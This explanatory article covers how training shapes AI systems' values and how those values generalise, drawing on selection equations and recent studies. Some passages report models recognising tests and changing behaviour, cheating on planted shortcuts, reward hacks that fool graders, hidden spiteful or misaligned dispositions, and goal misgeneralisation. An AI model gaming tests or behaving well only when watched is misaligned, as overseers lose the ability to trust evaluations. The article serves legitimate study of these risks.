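# How training shapes the moral values of AI systems and how those values generalise

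## What it means for a trained AI system to have values

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents", which carry out longer tasks by running code, searching the web and operating other software. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it rather than by writing out rules. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training procedure changes those numbers in small steps that bring the outputs closer to what the developers reward.

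Much of the behaviour that training produces affects other people. A chatbot may tell a user an unwelcome truth or hide it, and an agent that handles insurance claims may treat two claimants alike or favour one. Researchers therefore speak of an AI system's values. They ask which values training instils and whether those values hold in situations that the training did not cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers publish alignment targets, which are written descriptions of the values they want their models to have, but these documents change a model only through training.

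### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text from a very large collection of web pages, books and code, and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did come next would have had a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers −log p(next token | text so far), averaged over the whole collection. This improves the model's ability to continue any text as its author would have, and texts of the same length count equally, whatever their moral content. The result is a "base model", which may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

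Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired only with answers they approve of. This makes each token of the approved answers more probable, using the same arithmetic as pretraining. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clean example in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, because they trained models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. For each value, they generated 5,000 relevant prompts, sampled answers that leaned towards the value, discarded those that failed to express it and fine-tuned base models on the rest.

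Preference optimisation trains a model on bad answers as well as good ones. The model sees a prompt with two answers, one marked better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. If Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since that copy, the loss for one pair is −log σ(β(Δ<sub>better</sub> − Δ<sub>worse</sub>)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the copy. Training strengthens whatever separates the better answers from the worse ones across thousands of pairs, including differences that the people who marked them never had in mind. Liu and colleagues searched public preference data for pairs in which one answer clearly fitted a value better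 than the other, and found enough to build sets of 4,000 pairs for 49 of their 66 values.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given answer, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or a second model trained on human judgements. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. In the simplest version, one score covers the whole attempt, so every step of a high-scoring attempt becomes more probable, even one that contributed nothing or merely fooled the grader.

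### Values as standards for choice

These procedures act on tokens and scores rather than directly on values, so an observer has to infer a model's values from its behaviour. That requires a definition of values. Liu and colleagues take theirs from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 described values as standards that guide action and noted that they become most apparent when challenged. Accurate answers are therefore weak evidence of honesty when the model has no reason to give inaccurate ones. They are stronger evidence when a user who has put his savings into a restaurant asks whether his plan is sound, and the model tells him it isn't.

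Formally, a scenario consists of a description d and a set A of two actions, of which the agent must take exactly one. A value is a function V that selects one of these actions, V(d, A). The scenario is a value conflict only if two values select different actions, v₁(d, A) ≠ v₂(d, A), because otherwise the agent's choice wouldn't show which value governs it. Observers can then score a model's adherence to a value by how closely its actions match the actions that value selects over many conflicts. Liu and colleagues use the same scores to measure how training on one value affects another.

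This definition is about how a system behaves, not whether it is conscious. An auditor can tell from a bank's lending decisions that its policy puts repayment before compassion, without asking whether the bank feels anything. Likewise, attributing honesty to a language model means predicting what it will output when honesty conflicts with another aim, such as pleasing the user.

Suppose a shop trains a model to handle refunds, and the model learns to be fair to customers. The *reach* of this value is the range of situations in which it governs the model's behaviour, which might include marking exams or writing software that screens tenants. Its *scope of concern* is the set of beings whose interests the model counts and the weight each gets. That set might include the shop's suppliers or the people who live beside the warehouse. Reach and scope can vary independently. A model could favour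 customers' interests in every task while cheating suppliers in all of them, which would be long reach with narrow scope. Another could have broader scope but short reach if it treated every party to a refund dispute fairly but showed no fairness when programming.

### Five attitudes that can look alike

Fair refunds are also compatible with several attitudes towards others' welfare. A system's objective can be written as G + Σwᵢuᵢ, where G is whatever the system pursues apart from others' welfare, uᵢ is how well things go for party i, and wᵢ is the weight the system gives party i for its own sake. Under impartial concern, the weights are positive and equal. Under in-group preference, members of the system's own group get higher weights because they are members. A system that cooperates as a means has weights of zero but helps others when their response serves G. An indifferent system also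 has weights of zero, but it doesn't respond to what others could do in return, and any help it gives is a by-product of its task. A spiteful system has negative weights. In the shop's training data, customers pay, come back and leave ratings that the grader uses, and all five attitudes could produce the same polite and correct refunds.

An experimenter can distinguish impartial concern from in-group preference by keeping a claim the same and changing who makes it. Suppose a customer and a passer-by suffer the same damage from a shop's delivery van, with equal evidence and an equal legal right to compensation. The legal right must be equal because a shop may properly owe its customers things it does not owe strangers. A model with impartial concern settles both claims the same way, while one with in-group preference finds reasons to doubt the passer-by.

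In-group preference and cooperation as a means lead to different behaviour once the customer has nothing left to offer. If the shop is closing for good tomorrow, with no more ratings or repeat business, a model that favours customers as customers will still pay the refund, but a model that was fair in order to earn good ratings no longer has a reason to.

Cooperation as a means differs less from indifference, since a system of either kind gives no weight to others for their own sake. An exchange that the training never included can distinguish them. For example, a supplier might offer faster deliveries next month if the model settles an invoice early today. A system that cooperates as a means accepts when the gain exceeds the cost, whereas an indifferent system that pays refunds because it learned a refund routine treats this supplier like any other.

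To tell indifference from spite, the experimenter gives the model a chance to spoil a rival's harmless project when doing so would slightly set back its own task, gain it nothing and go undetected. An indifferent model leaves the rival alone, while a spiteful one spoils the project. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an analysis by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences under at least some conditions. The motive may cover everyone, only those who seem to have wronged the agent, or only members of a certain group, so the experimenter also has to test the model after a provocation and with rivals from different groups. An agent without any spite may still punish a rival as a deterrent, so the test has to rule this out by making the encounter the last one and having no witnesses.

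The same analysis explains why ordinary training may fail to expose spite. When a procedure selects agents by rank, harming a competitor raises an agent's chance of coming first, so an agent that only wants to win will sabotage others as readily as a spiteful one. A harsh disposition can also stay hidden among agents that cooperate because each would retaliate forever after a single betrayal. Nobody betrays anyone, so the retaliation never happens and training does not soften it. Macé and colleagues offer this as a toy example, but it shows how a harsh disposition can survive training while producing exemplary cooperation.

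### Three ways of measuring values

The easiest way to measure a model's values is to ask it questions such as "How important is privacy to you?" and rank the answers, but stated values predict choices poorly. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the rankings that two models stated with the rankings implied by their choices in a set of dilemmas. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.115 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and −0.318 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first when they had to choose. Their choices were also more consistent across contexts than their stated values were across rewordings of the question, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

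Forced choices follow directly from the definition of a value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 36 scenarios. In one, an upstream nation plans a dam that would secure its regional dominance but cause severe droughts downstream. In another, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse. Liu and colleagues use 11,188 machine-written conflicts among their 66 values. Forced choices make the results clearer but somewhat less realistic, because life seldom offers exactly two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that answers to such dilemmas depend heavily on framing and generalise poorly, and that models shift from "protective" towards "personal" values when they are not limited to two options. Its own protocol keeps the conflict but allows more than two answers.

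Behaviour during tasks comes closest to what researchers want to know. They give the model a long assignment to carry out as an agent and record what it does when it encounters a warning, a restriction or a tempting shortcut. This avoids relying on the model's account of itself, but each observation takes far more resources, and the researchers have usually planted the conflict.

### Models that recognise tests

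All three methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) checked whether models can tell tests from real use by asking 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some of each kind. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of the six models it studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

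It is less clear that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, although models on their best behaviour in tests would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* cites OpenAI's figures showing that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when the prompt correctly said that the test concerned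 respect for warnings, and 18% when the prompt said that it concerned resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads).

A small experiment from November 2026 appears to conflict with OpenAI's finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative. The conflict may also be smaller than it appears, because the added line announces a test and, by stating that the test measures behaviour, hints at the objective too.

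If a model can recognise when it is being tested, each of these methods can mislead. A direct question about values is obviously a test, and the reply may show only what the model has learned to say to such questions. A dilemma about a dam is nearly as easy to recognise. In planted tasks the error can run in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being tested or badly because nothing in the simulation seems real. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test has a very narrow form of honesty, and tests it can recognise will not reveal that limit, however many are run.

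OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats test awareness as a question of external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test. The company combines fixed evaluations for known risks with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial auditing, a form of stress-testing. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI also reports that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often, so a newer model can suspect a test that its predecessor took for real use.

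One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the sharp conflicts that show values most clearly may well be that rare in ordinary use. To study those conflicts, researchers still have to stage them and accept some risk that the model will recognise the test.

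## How training makes some dispositions more common than others

Reinforcement learning selects among a model's own outputs. In one training step, a shop's refund model might receive a customer's complaint and write 16 replies to it. It draws each token at random according to its current probabilities, so the replies differ. Some apologise, some run long, and some check the purchase record before they decide. A grader scores all 16 replies, and the training procedure calculates each reply's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the reply's own. The advantage is positive for replies that scored above average and negative for those that scored below. The update then raises or lowers each reply's probability according to its advantage.

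A *trait* is any disposition whose frequency an observer can measure in a model's outputs, such as checking the record, flattering the customer or cheating. A trait tends to spread when replies with it score higher than replies to the same prompt without it, and whatever feature of training creates this gap is a *selection pressure*. The prompt has to be the same because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose the refund model jokes more often in easy cases, which it also decides correctly more often. Joking then correlates with high scores across the run, but a reply with a joke scores no higher than the other replies to the same complaint, so training puts no pressure on joking.

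### The replicator equation

Biologists describe the spread of a type through a population with the replicator equation. A type's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to the gap between the type's fitness and the average fitness. RL has a close equivalent, with the score in place of fitness. Let p be the share of outputs that have a trait, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The change in one small step is

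Δp = η · p · (R<sub>with</sub> − R<sub>average</sub>) = η · p(1 − p) · (R<sub>with</sub> − R<sub>without</sub>),

where R<sub>with</sub> and R<sub>without</sub> are the average scores of outputs with and without the trait. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the trait is very rare or nearly universal. It disappears from the equation for the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ ln(p/(1 − p)) = η · (R<sub>with</sub> − R<sub>without</sub>).

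The log-odds of a trait rise at each step by the learning rate times the trait's average reward advantage. Suppose a trait appears in 1% of outputs, a log-odds of about −4.6, and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per step. It reaches 50%, a log-odds of zero, after about 92 steps. Most of the growth comes late, because the trait is still in fewer than 3% of outputs after 20 steps and only about 9% after 46. A trait that starts at 1% and has no advantage stays at 1% throughout training.

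According to the smooth equation, a trait that starts at 0.01% takes about 184 steps to become common, only twice as long as one that starts at 1%. The equation is misleading for traits this rare, because a score can reinforce only what the model produces, and a procedure that samples 64 outputs per step would see such a trait about once in 156 steps. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* bases its case on the fact that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates. Developers could therefore influence the result by changing what the model tries as well as what the grader rewards.

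The equation is exact for very small steps if training uses *natural policy gradient* and the model is an idealised one that can adjust the probability of each output separately. Natural policy gradient is a form of RL that measures the size of an update by how far the output probabilities move, whereas ordinary updates measure it by how far the parameters move. Every output's log-probability then rises by η times its advantage, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and adding up the probabilities of the outputs that share a trait gives the formula above. The figure of 92 steps also assumes that the advantage stays constant, though in practice it may grow. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, summarises a framework in which highly rewarded behaviours become more skilful as well as more frequent, and reinforce the motivation behind them at the expense of other motivations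 the model might have acted on.

Real networks depart from the ideal because the same parameters produce every output, so reinforcing one reply changes the probability of others, including replies to prompts that were not in the batch. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this case, which it calls "replicator-like". Apart from noise, the probability πᵢ of output i changes by η · πᵢ · fᵢ. Here fᵢ takes the place of fitness and is a sum over every output j that the model might sample. Each output j contributes according to its probability, its advantage and a coefficient Kᵢⱼ for how strongly reinforcing it affects output i. The simple replicator equation is the special case in which fᵢ reduces to output i's own advantage. The noise arises because each step uses only some of the prompts and only some of the model's possible answers.

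### Traits that do not affect the score

If a value makes no difference to the score, R<sub>with</sub> equals R<sub>without</sub> and the replicator equation predicts no change. For example, if a grader checks only whether the refund was correct, training doesn't favour caring about the customer over resenting her or giving her no thought, as long as the decisions are the same.

Some of the best evidence for this gap in RL concerns how models reason. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and many training runs score only the answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied how the language of that reasoning changes. They define language drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from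 another. They proved that training on answers alone permits unlimited drift with no fall in the expected score. Supervised fine-tuning on complete examples sets a finite limit, because the model also has to match the reasoning in the examples.

The proof shows only that drift can happen. To test whether it does, Sullivan and Koller ran experiments and found more drift under RL than under supervised fine-tuning when the task was new to the model, meaning that training could not simply draw out an ability the base model already had. Separate RL runs that began with the same model and data also developed different linguistic habits, because the fixed score did not determine how the model used language.

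A developer can close such a gap by scoring the neglected trait too, though this may reduce the model's performance. Sullivan and Koller cite work on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixing made the reasoning more readable but the model worse at its tasks. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest score a model can reach. This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the best-scoring model puts all its probability on one answer per question, whereas people give a range of answers. A model that is always right in plain English would therefore count as having drifted without limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can be entirely in the answers, and that they haven't established how much a given cap reduces reward in practice.

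### How training amplifies early luck

Two traits with equal scores keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but not under ordinary updates. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL affects the outcome, explains why with a toy model. The model chooses among three actions, each with one adjustable parameter, and a softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities. An ordinary update changes each parameter in proportion to the action's advantage times its probability, because an action contributes to updates only as often as the model samples it.

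Suppose actions A and B both score 1 and action C scores 0, and the model starts with probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%. The average score is 0.4, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.6. But A's parameter rises by 0.18η and B's by only 0.06η, because the model samples A three times as often. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows, which makes the next update more uneven. Geodesic proves that in continuous time the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good actions always shifts in favour of the one that started out more likely, as long as some worse action remains.

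The same rule greatly slows the rise of a rare trait. Suppose a model has only two options, and the one with the trait starts with a probability of 1%. The ordinary update raises that option's log-odds by 2p(1 − p) times the replicator amount, where p is the option's current probability. That factor is about a fiftieth at the start. With the same nominal step size as before, the option takes about 1,080 steps to reach 50%, compared with 92 under the replicator update.

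Geodesic then replaced the smooth average with updates that each use a handful of samples, as in real RL. It started 20 runs with A and B exactly equal. Some ended almost entirely at A and others almost entirely at B, depending on which action came up more often in the first few steps. Smaller batches and higher learning rates widened the spread, while larger batches and lower rates brought the runs closer to the smooth prediction.

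A behaviour that starts out more common can also grow faster for a while than one that scores higher. In Geodesic's second toy model, a faithful way of doing a task succeeds 80% of the time, for an average score of 0.8, while a hack that fools the grader always scores 1. Early on, nearly every attempt fails, so the average score across all attempts is close to zero, and the faithful method gains faster as long as it is more than 1.25 times as likely as the hack. A model that starts with few hacks therefore learns the task properly first. But as the faithful method takes over, the average score climbs towards 0.8. The faithful method's advantage over that average shrinks to nothing, while the hack still has an advantage of 0.2, so with enough training the hack takes over. When Geodesic added random sampling, even starting points that had looked safe without it sometimes led to early hacking,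 because a run happened to sample the hack in its first steps and then reinforced it.

Geodesic's third model applies the same arithmetic to motives. Three patterns of internal processing compete: one that usually fails, an aligned one, and a misaligned one that succeeds as often as the aligned one in training but behaves badly elsewhere. Because the two successful patterns receive equal scores, the one that started ahead pulls further ahead. Geodesic compared three runs that looked identical in training, and only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in new situations.

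Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way. They cover a single task, and the exact dynamics depend on the softmax parameters. In a real network, the spillover between outputs could weaken or strengthen the feedback. Geodesic cites some experimental support from Barzdukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to contain a mixture of behaviours and found that RL could then produce similar dynamics in these purpose-built models.

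Another experiment produced more striking differences between runs, but their cause is harder to identify. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts concerned the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward between 0 and 9 without being given any criteria, and half the runs used a different wording for this request. One copy came to claim human-like feelings, another became a Party loyalist, another wrote incoherent strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Luck in sampling must have played a part, since runs with the same wording also differed. However, each copy graded itself while it was changing, so the runs soon had different graders, and early luck could affect the scoring as well as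 the answers. Zhong describes the work as a toy project. The drift in Sullivan and Koller's runs is cleaner evidence, because the score stayed fixed.

### Traits that spread without reward

A trait can also spread because it occurs together with another trait that raises the score. Suppose the refund model's grader rewards correct decisions, and checking the purchase record makes decisions correct, but only 5% of replies check it at first. Suppose the model also learned to check records largely from text about fraud investigators, so 80% of the replies that check the record treat the customer as a suspect, compared with 10% of the other replies. Suspicion has no effect on the score and initially appears in 13.5% of all replies.

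If each training step raises the log-odds of checking the record by 0.05, then under the replicator equation half of replies check it after about 59 steps. By then 45% of replies show suspicion. As checking becomes universal, that figure levels off at 80%, the rate of suspicion among replies that checked the record at the start. The grader never rewarded suspicion itself, and a developer who read only the scores would see a model getting better at refunds. Biologists call this effect genetic hitchhiking, in which a neutral gene spreads because it sits near a useful one on a chromosome.

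The remaining 20% of record-checking replies were polite and scored just as well, which suggests two remedies. Developers could penalise suspicion, so that polite replies score higher than suspicious ones. Or, before RL begins, they could train the model on examples that check the record politely. This would weaken the association between checking and suspicion, so suspicion would level off at a lower rate.

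In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande published what is now the standard equation for how selection changes traits that vary by degree, Δz̄ = Gβ. Here z̄ is a list of average traits, β is a list of how strongly selection acts directly on each trait, and G is a matrix of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. With two traits, the average of the first changes by G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂. Even if selection does not act directly on the first trait, so that β₁ is zero, its average still changes whenever G₁₂ and β₂ are not zero. For example, a farmer who breeds cows only for milk yield can also change their fertility, because some genes affect both.

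*Steepest Paths First* (2026) derives a counterpart of Lande's equation for the first step of RL and applies it to answer length, a trait that often changes during training even when nobody scores it. The equation measures both the trait and the reward relative to their averages for the same prompt. The paper predicts changes in length using only the model as it was before RL, then compares the predictions with the changes observed early in training in three settings. It reports that the model's initial geometry explains both why standard training lengthens answers and why different prompts and budgets can reverse the trend. It also found that a tiny part of an update can have a large effect on a trait. One component held 0.0115% of the update's squared size but lengthened answers by more than half as much as another component shortened them. Per unit of squared size, its effect on length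 was about 4,600 times as large as the other component's. A developer who looked only at how far the parameters had moved could easily miss such a change.

Values are harder to measure than length, so the same method could predict a change in honesty or suspicion only if those traits can be measured reliably in individual answers. The equation also describes only the first step of training, before the model's behaviour and the relations between its traits have begun to change.

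### The Price equation and Trait Selection Decomposition

The biologist George Price published a general way to account for such changes in 1970. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · δ).

In the first term, z is the value of an individual's trait and w is its number of offspring relative to the average. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, δ is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent, so this term covers changes during inheritance. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population, whatever causes the change. It is a way to organise an explanation of what happened, but it predicts the next generation only if we know both terms in advance.

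For RL, the "individuals" can be the possible outputs to a prompt, and w is an output's new probability divided by its old one. A given text either has a trait or lacks it, so δ is zero and the change in the trait's share is Cov(w, z). If w is 1 plus η times the output's advantage, this becomes the replicator equation. With the more realistic fᵢ from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, the covariance separates into the effect of the outputs' own advantages, the spillover from reinforcing other outputs, and random variation from sampling.

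A trait can covary with scores because it raises them or only because it accompanies another trait that does. Suspicion and record-checking both covary with the refund model's scores. To test whether suspicion raises them, a researcher could rewrite the suspicious replies politely without changing the decisions, then have the grader score them again. If the scores stay the same, suspicion only accompanied a trait that raised them.

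Splitting the total can also reveal opposing pressures that the average level of a trait would not show on its own. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) did this in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, using a simulation of people who harvest a renewable resource. Individual selection favoured taking as much as possible, but where resources were local, selection between groups favoured restraint strongly enough to outweigh it.

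*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The Price equation addresses the same question about traits in biology. Van der Weij, Schindler and their colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety group. They verified TSD empirically across several RL pipelines and models.

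Apollo Research's practical aim is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause. The same rise in a trait may need a different response depending on its cause. If cheating spreads because the grader rewards it, the developer has to fix the grader. If it spreads because it accompanies some useful skill, the grader may be sound and the fault may lie in the model's starting habits. If it spread in one run out of ten because of a few unlucky samples, larger batches or a fresh run may be enough. Discussions of how training changes traits have relied mainly on qualitative arguments, and measuring the pressures would give people who disagree something to test.

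### Differences from natural selection

The equations from biology carry over to RL more easily than the picture of organisms competing to survive. In RL, the "population" is the collection of outputs that one model might write, each with a probability, and these outputs don't reproduce or need a drive to survive. New variants come from random sampling of tokens instead of mutation. The effects of selection also spill over far more broadly than in an ordinary population. An update that makes good refund decisions more probable may change how the same model writes code, whereas a heron that catches more fish leaves more herons like itself but doesn't directly affect what foxes inherit.

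Developers also choose what the grader rewards, and they can change it partway through a run if they dislike the result. This gives them much more control than anyone has over natural evolution, where no one chose reproductive success as the standard. That control depends on the grader measuring what they intended. If the grader has a flaw, it applies that flaw consistently, and the model may learn to exploit it before the developers notice.

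RL also assigns credit to individual parameters. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and a gene's effect shows up only statistically, over many organisms and generations. In training, by contrast, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the probability of each token the model wrote. Training then makes larger changes to the parameters that contributed more to a rewarded output. However, backpropagation doesn't identify which parts of the output earned the score.

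Some researchers therefore apply selection to the model's internal processing. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, adopts an earlier definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation within the AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the actions would have differed without it, and selection increases or reduces that influence. In the refund example, suspicion might be such a pattern. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* refers to a hypothesis that training reinforces such internal features along with the outputs they help produce. If that is right, suspicion that became more common through training on refund decisions could also appear in tasks where there is no record to check.

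It is harder to say what training selects. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with the idea that circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, are units of selection under gradient descent, much as genes are in evolution. He came to think that this idea assumes an answer to the hardest question. Its predictions depend on how one defines a circuit and its environment, and the obvious definitions seem inconsistent. For example, there is no agreed way to count the circuits that make a model suspicious, although an observer can count how many replies treat the customer as a suspect.

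## Why the same training data fit several different values

Training compares outputs, so it cannot separate two values that lead to the same outputs. Suppose every complaint in the shop's training data comes from a customer. "Treat customers fairly" and "treat everyone fairly" then lead to the same replies and the same scores. In the notation for value conflicts, v₁(d, A) = v₂(d, A) for every scenario in training, but the two values lead to different actions once a supplier complains. Collecting more customer complaints would not separate them.

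Many other rules fit the data too. If each scenario offers two actions, a network that chose correctly throughout training could still respond to 20 new scenarios in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Almost all of these are arbitrary mixes of choices that nobody would call a value, and trained networks seldom behave like them. Something besides the data must therefore narrow the possibilities. The network's architecture, its starting state and the training procedure make some solutions easier to reach than others, an effect researchers call *inductive bias*.

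### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as going for the coin.

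Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in a new situation but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one its developers chose. An agent that forgot how to jump would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability. They think a competent agent with the wrong goal could be more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

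Sometimes even the developers' intention is unclear. In a second experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, but the training did not specify whether the goal was yellow things or lines. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested how much such an agent's behaviour in *CoinRun* depended on the coin. Their agent collected it in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that just kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.5%. They thought the small difference probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. They then used a proprietary algorithm, ACE, to compare the training levels with unlabelled images from new ones and produce two hypotheses about the reward. The images didn't show which reward the developers had meant, so a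 person had to choose the coin after looking at a picture illustrating each hypothesis. After further training on that choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for a version that pursued both hypotheses equally, without the human choice.

Developers can also reduce the ambiguity by changing the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of it. A few examples in which two values lead to different actions can therefore be more useful for training than thousands in which both lead to the same action, provided the developers have thought of both values.

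### Deep values and shallow features

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) created a similar ambiguity for language models. They showed a model a series of choices that a user had made between AI tools. In one series, the user always picked a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The user might care about avoiding harm or might just like formal language. They then swapped the styles, so that the harm-avoiding tool wrote informally and the justice-promoting tool wrote formally, and had the model predict which one the user would choose.

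The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. For the shallow features, Ashkinaze and colleagues used 20 pairs of preferences that people had rated as minor and widely applicable, with neither side clearly better. If v₁ is the value the user has always favoured and s₂ is the feature the user has always rejected, the *deep value generalisation rate* over K test questions is

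(1/K) · Σ 1[prediction = (v₁, s₂)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the model predicts that option and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the shallow feature scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

All nine models scored below 0.5, and the overall rate was 0.30:

| Model family | Smaller models | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | Flash-Lite: 0.34 | Flash: 0.40 |
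| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | nano: 0.35; mini: 0.23 | GPT-4.1: 0.24 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | mini: 0.27 | GPT-4o: 0.25 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 8B: 0.37 | 70B: 0.24 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. The smaller model did better in three of five comparisons within families, and the average difference was only 0.07. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 also made almost no difference, as one would expect when every example contains the same ambiguity. Which value the user favoured mattered more, with a rate of 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism.

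Both predictions fit the examples equally well, so a low rate shows which explanation the models favoured, not that they answered incorrectly. Ashkinaze and colleagues also told the models explicitly to follow the deeper value. This settled which prediction was right, but the rate rose only to 0.33. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. The models did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have difficulty working out the value from the choices.

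However, the benchmark is only indirect evidence about training. The examples appeared in the prompt and did not change the models' parameters, and the models were predicting a user's choice rather than making their own. The models are also several generations old. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest treating the results as a measure of the inductive biases left by earlier training.

### Predicting which value an agent learns

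The result of training on ambiguous data can still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict what agents would pursue from their training history alone. They trained 298 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many agents were then trained on a different goal, and some mazes also contained a distractor object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes that had never appeared in training. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

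The agents had fairly consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, even though training had never rewarded a choice between them. To test this, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was σ(score<sub>A</sub> − score<sub>B</sub>). Among the agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to part of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the preferences more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem, so the dominant feature must depend on details of the network and the objects.

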